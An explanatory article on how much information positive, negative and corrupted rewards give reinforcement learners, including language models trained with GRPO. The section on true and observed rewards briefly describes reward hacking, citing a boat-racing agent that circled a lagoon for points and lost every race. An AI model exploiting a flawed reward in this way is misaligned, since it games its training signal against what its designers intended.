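# Information content of negative and adversarial reward signals in reinforcement learning

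## Reinforcement learning and what it means for a reward to inform

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to take highly rewarded actions more often. The reward rates the action taken but doesn't identify the best one, whereas in supervised learning the program sees the correct answer regardless of what it did. A reinforcement learner has only rewards to learn from, and some of them may be low, mistaken, or chosen by someone who wants it to fail. The information content of these rewards is how much the program can learn from them about which action is best.

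The idea of learning from reward and punishment is older than the computer. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a "Law of Effect": satisfaction strengthens the tie between a situation and a response, and discomfort weakens it. He later revised the law, partly because reward and punishment turned out to have different effects on animals. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a similar machine, in which a pain stimulus cancelled tentative settings and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent.

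### One question, four answers

Suppose a learner is asked "What is 17 × 6?" and can reply 102, 96, 112 or 92. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose, is a list of probabilities: 0.4 for 102, 0.3 for 96, 0.2 for 112 and 0.1 for 92. Giving a reply is an action, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here one question and one reply. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.4. This is also the pass rate, the probability that an attempt by the current policy succeeds.

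Many tasks have longer episodes. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the general setting, in which the learner repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, moves to a new state and receives a reward, aiming for the largest total reward. A language model also takes many small steps, because it writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). But the reward usually arrives only once the text is complete, so researchers commonly treat the whole text as a single action. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to grade text, does this. The model is then like the single-step learner described earlier, but with vastly more possible replies.

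Rewards come mainly from verifiers and reward models. Where an answer can be checked, a verifier (a program, model or person) scores attempts as right or wrong. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) describes the usual rule-based verifier as returning 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise. Where no check exists, developers show people two outputs, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set out the standard recipe, in which the probability that a person prefers the first output is a logistic function of its reward minus the second output's reward. Equal rewards imply a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 implies about 73%. The fitting procedure searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, and developers train the policy on the fitted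 rewards. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that on matters of taste there may be no true reward function for the fitted one to approximate.

### The policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses some form of policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward J:

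$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer the learner gave, and π(y | x) is the probability of that answer. Moving θ along the gradient of the logarithm makes y more likely. A is the advantage, the reward minus what was expected. *BAPO* (2025), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, defines it as how much better an action is than the expected action under the current policy. The update makes y more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

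The simplest learner keeps one adjustable number, a preference, for each answer, and it exponentiates and rescales these preferences to get each answer's probability π. With a step size of 1, giving an answer y with advantage A changes the preference for y by A(1 − π(y)) and the preference for every other answer b by −A·π(b). If the learner answers 102 and earns a reward of 1, the advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the preference for 102 rises by 0.36, while those for 96, 112 and 92 fall by 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. If the advantage were negative, the preference for 102 would fall and the other three would rise.

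The baseline is the number subtracted from the reward to get the advantage, here 0.4. REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, has no baseline and multiplies by the raw reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the answer lowers the variance of the update and leaves it unbiased. The update stays unbiased because probabilities always sum to one, so a constant applied to every answer pushes up exactly as much as it pushes down. The table shows this calculation for the preference of the right answer, 102.

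| Reward if right / wrong | Baseline | Change after a right answer | Change after a wrong answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | none | +0.60 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 0 / −1 | none | 0 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| 101 / 100 | none | +60.6 | −40 | +0.24 |
| any of the above | expected reward | +0.36 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

Reward-only and punishment-only schemes push this policy the same way on average, but the individual pushes scatter differently around that average. With rewards of 101 and 100 and no baseline, the learner would need about 42,000 attempts at a fixed policy before the average push of 0.24 was as large as the typical error in estimating it.

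Computing a baseline used to mean training a second network to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with that network in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i in a group is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where rᵢ is that answer's reward, m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of five answers are right, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each right answer gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question. Had a verifier accepted just one of 64, that answer would have received about +7.9 and each of the others −0.13. The full method also limits the size of each step and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.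 In their experiment it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of all answers sampled for the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation, so the scoring schemes 1/0, 0/−1 and +1/−1 all produce identical advantages. An answer gets a negative advantage only when its reward is below that mean.

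### Moving the zero point

Whether a reward is "negative" depends partly on where the designer put zero. If every episode has the same length, the choice of zero doesn't change which policy is best. For example, suppose a quiz has five compulsory questions, and the learner gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy it can find gets three right and a weaker one gets two, for totals of 3 and 2. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the totals to −2 and −3, so the same policy is still best even though the learner now receives only zeros and penalties.

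If the learner can leave at any time, leaving at once earns 0 under both scorings. Staying earns 3 under the original scoring but −2 after the subtraction, so the best policy is then to leave without answering anything.

The opposite error is also possible. Knox and colleagues consider a learner that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is two steps away and the episode ends after at most ten steps. Going straight to the goal scores −2, and wandering for all ten steps scores −10. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step earn +1 and changes the totals to 2 and 10, so the learner will avoid the goal.

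This matters for rewards fitted to human preferences, because choices between equally long stretches of behaviour give no information about the zero point. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount, so it cancels in the comparison. Knox and colleagues found that the standard preference model did catastrophically badly without a correction in small grid worlds with episodes of varying length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat each finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of 0. All episodes then have the same length, and the reward in the final state fixes the zero point.

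A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues, restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers the general case for tasks with a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. A designer may assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Summed over an episode, the additions cancel in pairs, so every policy from a given start gains or loses the same amount. A constant bonus c per step is the special case where Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. In tasks that end, however, the standard condition is that the potential must be zero in every final state. A nonzero constant potential breaks that condition, which is why the shift was safe in the compulsory quiz but harmful in the one with an exit.

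### Bits, and what a reward tells an observer

If neither the sign nor the size of a reward shows how much it teaches, some other measure has to. Information theory supplies one, the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For an unknown quantity X whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the total uncertainty is the entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

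If an observer thinks the four replies to 17 × 6 are equally likely to be right, the entropy is 2 bits. For a second observer, who gives 102 a 70% chance and each of the others 10%, it is 1.36 bits. The mutual information between X and a signal Y is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces the entropy, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). A coin toss carries no information about the right answer. A reliable hint about whether the answer exceeds 100 carries 1 bit for the first observer, because it leaves two candidates instead of four.

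For rewards, the natural choice of X is the best action. A reward informs a learner to the extent that it would change a rational observer's beliefs about which action is best. This observer knows how the rewards are produced and updates by the rules of probability. By this measure, the reward schemes 1/0 and 0/−1 are equally informative. The number of bits in a single verdict depends on the pass rate.

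*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) similarly builds a theory of agent design around learning about a target action, such as the optimal one. It cautions that reinforcement learning may need a different notion of information, since the bit was introduced to study communication systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead measures how much information a stand-in reward function carries about the whole true one. If the designer conveys the true function in a message of k bits, the mutual information between the two functions cannot exceed k, and the paper argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large k. This mutual information can be larger than the information about the best action. In the compulsory quiz, bits that pin down the zero point describe the reward function more exactly but don't help the agent choose an answer.

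The information in a reward signal also differs from what an algorithm learns from it. Suppose the learner answers 96 five times and the verifier rejects all five. A rational observer would rule out 96, but GRPO learns nothing because all five rewards equal their mean, which makes every advantage zero. *RePO* (2025), which reuses old samples partly to get around this, notes that the problem is worst on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Devidze defines a reward's informativeness as how much it speeds the learner towards the desired behaviour, and considers this hard to quantify. By that definition, a reward that is informative for one algorithm can be useless for another.

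### True and observed rewards

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. To allow for them, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward, which the designer intends an action to receive, from the observed reward, which the learner actually receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. A right-or-wrong verifier can err in two ways. It can reward a wrong attempt, such as 96 (a false positive), or it can refuse or penalise a right one (a false negative). The rate at which right attempts earn the reward minus the rate at which wrong attempts do, known as Youden's J, measures how well the verifier tells them apart.

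Bad signals come in five kinds, which can overlap:

- A randomly wrong reward differs from the true one through what *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls a noise process, as when a verifier flips one verdict in ten whatever the answer contains.
- An unrelated reward is just as likely to be high for a wrong answer as for a right one.
- An inverted reward tends to be higher for worse actions.
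- An exploitable reward pays for some kind of wrong attempt that the learner can find and repeat, like the boat-racing program in Everitt and colleagues that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.
- An opponent's reward comes from someone who alters the scores on purpose, often to steer the learner towards a policy of the attacker's choosing.

A learner cannot tell from the rewards alone which kind of verifier it is facing. Suppose the reply 102 earns 1 and the other replies earn 0. An honest verifier would give these rewards if 102 were the only right reply on the list, and a perfectly inverted one would give them if 102 were the only wrong reply. Everitt and colleagues formalized this symmetry. They measured regret, the true reward a learner misses out on compared with the best policy in hindsight, and showed that if every corruption function is possible, every learner's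 worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. An observer can get information from a reward only by assuming something about its source.

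## How many bits a success or a failure carries

A verdict is worth more to an observer who did not expect it. Information theory measures the surprise of an event as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If an observer gave a reply probability p of being right, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each outcome by how often it happens gives the average:

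$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information in a verdict, H(p), peaks at 1 bit when the probability of success p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The reply and the right answer together determine an honest verifier's verdict, so none of the uncertainty about the verdict is noise, and H(p) is also the mutual information between the verdict and the right answer. A verifier that makes random errors transmits less information about the right answer.

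| Chance of success | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.081 |

When the chance of success is 1%, each failure carries almost no information, and the rare successes supply 82% of the average information per attempt. When the chance of success is 90%, failures supply 71% of the average, although only one attempt in ten fails.

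A failure carries less information when there are more possible answers. If 1,000 answers are equally likely, the first failure rules out one of them and carries 0.0014 bits. The learner would have to try 500 different wrong answers to rule out half of the possibilities, which gives 1 bit in total. If only two answers are possible, a single failure identifies the correct one.

A failure can also leave an observer less certain than before. The observer from the previous section gave 102 a 70% chance and each of the other three replies 10%, an entropy of 1.36 bits. If the verifier rejects 102, the other three become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. The failure still carries 1.74 bits of surprise, because it moved the observer's beliefs a long way. A verdict must reduce uncertainty only on average, and here the average reduction is H(0.7), or 0.88 bits.

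### Comparison with seeing the right answer

If a supervised learner assigns probability p to the right answer, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits. A popular comparison plots this quantity alongside H(p). The two curves cross at p = 0.5, and above that point reinforcement learning appears to provide more information per example.

A verdict on one reply cannot carry more information on average than the right answer, because anyone who sees the right answer can work out the verdict on every reply. One particular verdict may seem to carry more, but its surprise should not be compared with an average over results. Suppose a learner gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its confidence matches its accuracy. Seeing the right answer yields 1.49 bits on average, the entropy of those probabilities. If the learner instead picks a reply according to the same probabilities and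 receives a verdict on it, the average is only 0.91 bits, which is H(p) for each answer weighted by how often the learner gives that answer. With only two possible answers the averages are equal, since rejecting one answer identifies the other. The advantage of seeing the right answer grows with the number of alternatives, and a language model choosing its next token has around 100,000.

The example also shows that when p is the pass rate, H(p) is an upper bound on the information the learner receives. This learner's pass rate is 0.38, and H(0.38) is 0.96 bits, slightly more than the 0.91 bits it receives.

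### Bits per episode

A language model usually receives one verdict after writing thousands of tokens. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that policy-gradient training absorbs on the order of one bit per episode. The company was testing low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one, called an adapter. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank measures how thin they are. The smallest ordinary adapter has rank 1.

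In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. In the company's experiments, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. The same arithmetic gives 5.3 million bits for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce its results.

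The formal argument starts from the policy-gradient update, which multiplies the advantage by ∇log π(y | x). The learner can compute ∇log π(y | x) from its own parameters and its own text without seeing any reward. Only the advantage depends on the reward function. Processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from, a fact called the data-processing inequality, and it follows that

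$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

where G is the update, R is the unknown reward function, A is the advantage and the history is everything the learner has already seen. If the advantage can take B different values, the bound is at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

The actual number of bits can be far lower. At a pass rate of 1%, 320,000 right-or-wrong verdicts carry at most about 26,000 bits. If no attempt succeeds, the advantage never varies and the bound is zero. Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients, because a learner that also predicts what it will observe could extract much more from an episode.

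The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates how much information a model receives per token. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token supplies at most about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens on a long task receives less than a millionth of a bit per token, so pretraining provides on the order of a million times more information for the same computation.

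These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay warns against reading them as amounts learned. It suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite these limits because it may build great skill in the tasks it targets while adding less breadth than pretraining did.

The shortage matters more the longer a learner spends at low pass rates. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate required the same amount of computation, a learner starting at one success in 100,000 would spend four-fifths of its training below 10%, where a verdict carries less than half a bit. But the known scaling laws describe how prediction loss falls, and they do not establish this relation for pass rates. If each tenfold drop in the error rate took the same amount of computation instead, raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% would take as much as raising it from 0 to 90%. Developers also avoid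 the lowest pass rates by pretraining the model first.

### Why a few bits can be enough

The number of bits in a signal doesn't measure how relevant they are to a task. Most of the information in pretraining text concerns details that don't matter to any given task, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while a reward for solving the task concerns only whether the model solved it. If the model already has the necessary knowledge, a few bits may be enough to select the right behaviour from those it can already produce.

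In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how few parameters they could train and still improve a model's reasoning. They built an adapter whose few trainable numbers scale fixed random matrices throughout the network, and trained it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 started at 76% accuracy, and GRPO raised this to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% and 84% with adapters of the same sizes.

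The adapter's thirteen parameters, at 16 bits each, occupy 208 bits. The training run produced about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), so the adapter could store only a tiny fraction of the information they might have carried, but that was enough for most of the improvement.

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to how easily signal can be separated from noise. With k attempts per question, the rewards supply at most k·H(p) bits. Features of an answer that affect the reward correlate with it, while irrelevant features cancel out over repeated attempts. A worked solution has no reward label, so a model trained to imitate it must store its incidental wording along with the useful reasoning.

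The evidence is limited to mathematical tasks, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The size of the main reported gain is also uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives the untrained Qwen model a score of 88.2% on GSM8K. However, training 13 parameters raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

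Other work also finds that reinforcement learning changes models in simple ways. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduced the accuracy of trained models with adapters containing 0.27% to 0.49% of the original number of parameters. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that the weights move in an almost straight line during training. Models extrapolated along that line from the first 15% of a run matched or beat the fully trained model on mathematics.

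A simple change can still contain many bits, though. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could store millions of bits. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that performance held steady across low ranks and then collapsed abruptly at high ones, a pattern that spare storage capacity alone would not predict. The paper concludes that the number of trainable parameters is an incomplete measure of how much an adapter can learn.

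A few well-targeted bits can be enough only when the model starts close to the desired behaviour. Learning a language from scratch through right-or-wrong verdicts would take far more information than those verdicts supply over a training run.

### Groups that all fail or all pass

GRPO can extract even less than these ceilings allow, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. The advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the result to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute no gradient. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model can still contribute one.

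*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this in practice. The experiment used 190 MATH problems on which a small model had either succeeded on all 512 attempts or failed all of them. During training on these problems, the advantage vanished and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

For a question with pass rate p and a group of G independent attempts, the probability of identical rewards is

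$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts, the chance that all of them get the same reward is 85% at a pass rate of 1%, about 19% at 90%, and 0.003% at 50%. Most of these uniform groups carry little information because their outcome was predictable, but GRPO discards the surprising ones too. For example, a model with a 90% pass rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times out of four. That result carries 13.3 bits of information, but GRPO still gives every attempt an advantage of zero. If the learner had used the expected reward of 0.9 as its baseline, each failure would have received an advantage of −0.9.

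In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on mathematics with a group of 16 attempts per question. Nearly 45% of groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that relative performance was lower where the model failed every attempt on more problems, with a correlation of −0.86. This does not show that the missing gradients caused the difference, since a weaker model will also fail more often.

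One remedy is to train on other questions. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that detects groups with identical rewards and samples again. Resampling requires extra attempts, so *LEEPS* (2026) tries to predict which questions will produce both passes and failures before the model answers them. Both methods raise the average information per verdict, but the model still learns nothing from the failed groups.

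Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, does use them. It treats the policy's own probability for an answer as a prediction that the answer is right, and trains the policy to make the observed verdicts as likely as possible. When a question has one right answer, the loss for a failure is −log(1 − π), the surprise formula from the start of this section. Its gradient is the same as that of a policy update in which a wrong answer y receives the reward

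$$\tilde r(y) = -\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the learner tries 96, 112 and 92, all wrong, and its policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary GRPO gives all three a reward of 0, so the learner learns nothing from them. The new rewards are −0.43, −0.25 and −0.11, so the most confident mistake receives the largest penalty. These differences come from probabilities the model already had, not from any extra information supplied by the verifier.

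GRPO's normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of −1.27, +0.10 and +1.17, so the update reinforces 92 even though the verifier rejected it. This may help the model explore, but it isn't evidence that 92 is a better answer than 96. Feng and colleagues found that their method consistently beat ordinary GRPO on MATH for two models, with most of the gain on the hardest problems.

Another method, RL-ZVP, builds its signal from the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a strong version of GRPO that stores difficult questions and returns to them later. The addition raised average scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across two small Qwen models and three types of task. Such a method may therefore add little once training revisits hard questions.

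A stronger model can supply information that the verdicts lack. It can score each token the learner wrote, but *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) found that on questions where every attempt failed, these scores mostly lowered the probability of the learner's tokens and gave no guidance towards a solution. The paper's method therefore also trains the learner on correct solutions written by the stronger model, which is equivalent to giving every token in them an advantage of +1. More information does not guarantee better results. In a comparison in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a method that learned from a teacher's predictions scored below GRPO on all six measures.

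### Near misses

The surprise formula suggests that plausible mistakes should teach more than absurd ones. A rejection carries 0.74 bits if the observer thought the answer was 40% likely to be correct, but 0.0014 bits, about 500 times less, if the observer thought it was 0.1% likely.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this with labelled wrong answers, outside reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on right answers to grade-school science questions and another on wrong answers. They then scored each option in a test question by subtracting the second copy's log-likelihood from the first copy's. Training on 6,615 right answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Accuracy rose suddenly, by nearly 15 percentage points, when the number of wrong answers went from 64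 to 128.

Wrong options from the same question worked best, ahead of answers to other science questions and text from an unrelated test. Hamdan and Yuret point out that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test questions, and conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned to separate right answers from plausible wrong ones. But even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, so some of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps from correcting the model's tendency to give certain phrases high probability after any question. The experiment also covers only multiple-choice questions, for which someone has already written plausible wrong answers.

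For open-ended mathematics, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model by rewarding it for well-formatted, convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They paired these with correct solutions and trained other models to prefer the correct ones, using a method that learns directly from pairs without a separate reward model. The comparison used models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

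| Model | After reinforcement learning | With ordinary mistakes | With plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The numbers are averages over seven benchmarks. Plausible mistakes gave the highest scores for all three models, while ordinary ones lowered the scores. But the gains over reinforcement learning alone were about half a point or less, and they varied by benchmark. The larger Qwen model improved from 11.0% to 14.7% on a set of competition problems and fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The results from Di and colleagues are better evidence for choosing plausible mistakes over ordinary ones than for adding this stage to every training run.

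### Grades, steps and critiques

A verifier can also make failures more informative by reporting more than pass or fail. If a program must pass ten tests, the number of tests passed has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few of them.

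Scores for single steps help locate a mistake. If a ten-step solution is wrong and the first error is equally likely to be at any step, identifying that step adds 3.3 bits to the verdict. Checking steps takes a lot of human labour, so some researchers estimate step quality from the model itself. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces RL-ZVP's entropy signal with a score that estimates how likely each token is to be correct. In a test that trained only on groups with identical rewards, this score gave results 3.2% better on average than RL-ZVP. Both methods used the same verdicts, so the improvement came from a better guess about which parts of each attempt deserved credit or blame.

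A written critique can carry more information than a bare rejection. Suppose a learner considers four answers to 17 × 6 equally likely and replies 96. A bare rejection carries 0.42 bits and leaves three candidates. A critique explaining that 7 × 6 is 42, not 36, lets the learner correct the sum to 102, and so provides the full 2 bits needed to identify the right answer.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a policy to write prompts for another language model and included critiques of earlier failures in the policy's input. With the critiques, training converged in fewer than half as many steps. The paper attributes this to higher mutual information between the policy's input and the best action, but it assumes this increase without measuring it. Because the policy reads the critiques directly, they can convey more than the one bit to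 which the reward is limited, but any mistakes in them would also reach the policy.

### Informativeness for a particular learner

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on how informative a reward is for a particular learner: the performance of its policy after it updates on that reward. For a small policy-gradient step they derive an approximation that needs no trial update. In the case of a single question it reduces to

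$$I(R) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2\,\bigl(q(a)-\bar q\bigr)\bigl(R(a)-\bar R\bigr)$$

Here q(a) is the true reward for answer a, R(a) is the designer's proposed reward, and bars denote averages under the current policy. The formula measures how closely the update from R(a) aligns with the direction that would improve true performance.

For the learner that gives 102 a probability of 0.4, a right-or-wrong reward scores 0.08. A constant reward scores 0. An inverted reward scores −0.08, even though an observer who knew about the inversion would get as many bits from it as from the right-or-wrong reward. If the learner gave 102 only a 1% chance and split the rest equally, the right-or-wrong reward would score about 0.0001. Doubling every reward doubles the score, so scores are comparable only between rewards of similar size.

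Devidze and colleagues used the measure to redesign rewards as a learner improved. In two small navigation tasks where the original reward arrived only at the goal, learners reached good behaviour much faster with these rewards than with the original reward or with redesigned rewards that ignored the learner's progress. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different poor policies. Computing the measure requires a target policy that already performs well, so it suits a teacher who knows the task but is little help to a developer whose model must discover the solution.

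## What a penalty does to a policy

A penalty lowers the probability of one answer. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must gain what that answer loses. Which answers gain depends on the probabilities the policy already had, since the penalty does not specify them.

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each token it could write next. Logits work like the preferences of the simple learner described earlier, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With the same update rule and a step size of 1, an advantage of −1 for answer y lowers its logit by 1 − π(y) and raises the logit of every other answer b by π(b).

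Suppose the policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is penalised. The logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, which multiplies the probabilities by 0.67, 1.35 and 1.11. Dividing by the new total, 0.92, gives new probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last answer is penalised. The logits change by +0.9, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle answer loses more than half its probability although it was not penalised. The most likely answer gains the probability that the other two lose, whether or not it is correct.

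| Policy before | Penalised answer | Policy after | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | first | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 1.30 → 1.41 |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | last | 0.956, 0.043, 0.002 | 0.52 → 0.27 |

For small steps, an unpenalised answer b gains probability exactly when

$$\pi(b) + \pi(y) > \sum_k \pi(k)^2$$

The sum on the right is never larger than the probability of the most likely answer, so penalising that answer raises the probability of every other answer. When the policy is concentrated, penalising an unlikely answer mostly raises the probability of the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

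The two cases help settle a disagreement about whether penalties make a policy more varied. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalties speed up a policy's collapse onto a few answers, because alternatives that are already likely gain the most probability. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that penalising likely tokens tends to raise entropy, while penalising unlikely ones lowers it. Tang, Zhan and colleagues saw the same pattern in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) when they changed the strength of penalties on the most and least likely tokens during training.

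A policy that learns from its own fresh attempts seldom receives a penalty for an unlikely answer, because it seldom gives one. As the earlier comparison of baselines showed, reward-only and punishment-only schemes push a policy the same way on average, so with fresh attempts and very small steps, it should learn the same thing on average from its failures alone as from its successes alone.

### Training on failures alone

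Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested positive and negative rewards separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive sample reinforcement updates the model only on right attempts, with a reward of +1, and negative sample reinforcement updates it only on wrong ones, with a reward of −1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem. They compared both methods with GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that estimates its baseline with a second network.

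They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is the share of problems the model can solve in 256 tries. The table gives both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two school competitions.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 / pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 / pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
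| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Weighted, favouring failures | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO and GRPO did. Training on successes alone gave the best pass@1 on the two competitions but lowered pass@256 on all three tests. The competition results at pass@256 are less certain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. On MATH, the model trained on failures solved the same share of problems in 256 tries as the untrained model. The penalties made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find,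 with little sign that they added new ones.

The model's entropy fits these results. It fell quickly when Zhu and colleagues trained on successes and stayed near its original level when they trained on failures. PPO and GRPO came in between.

Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the long reasoning switched off. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the reasoning switched on. Training on successes did not improve the score, apparently because it reinforced the way the model already answered.

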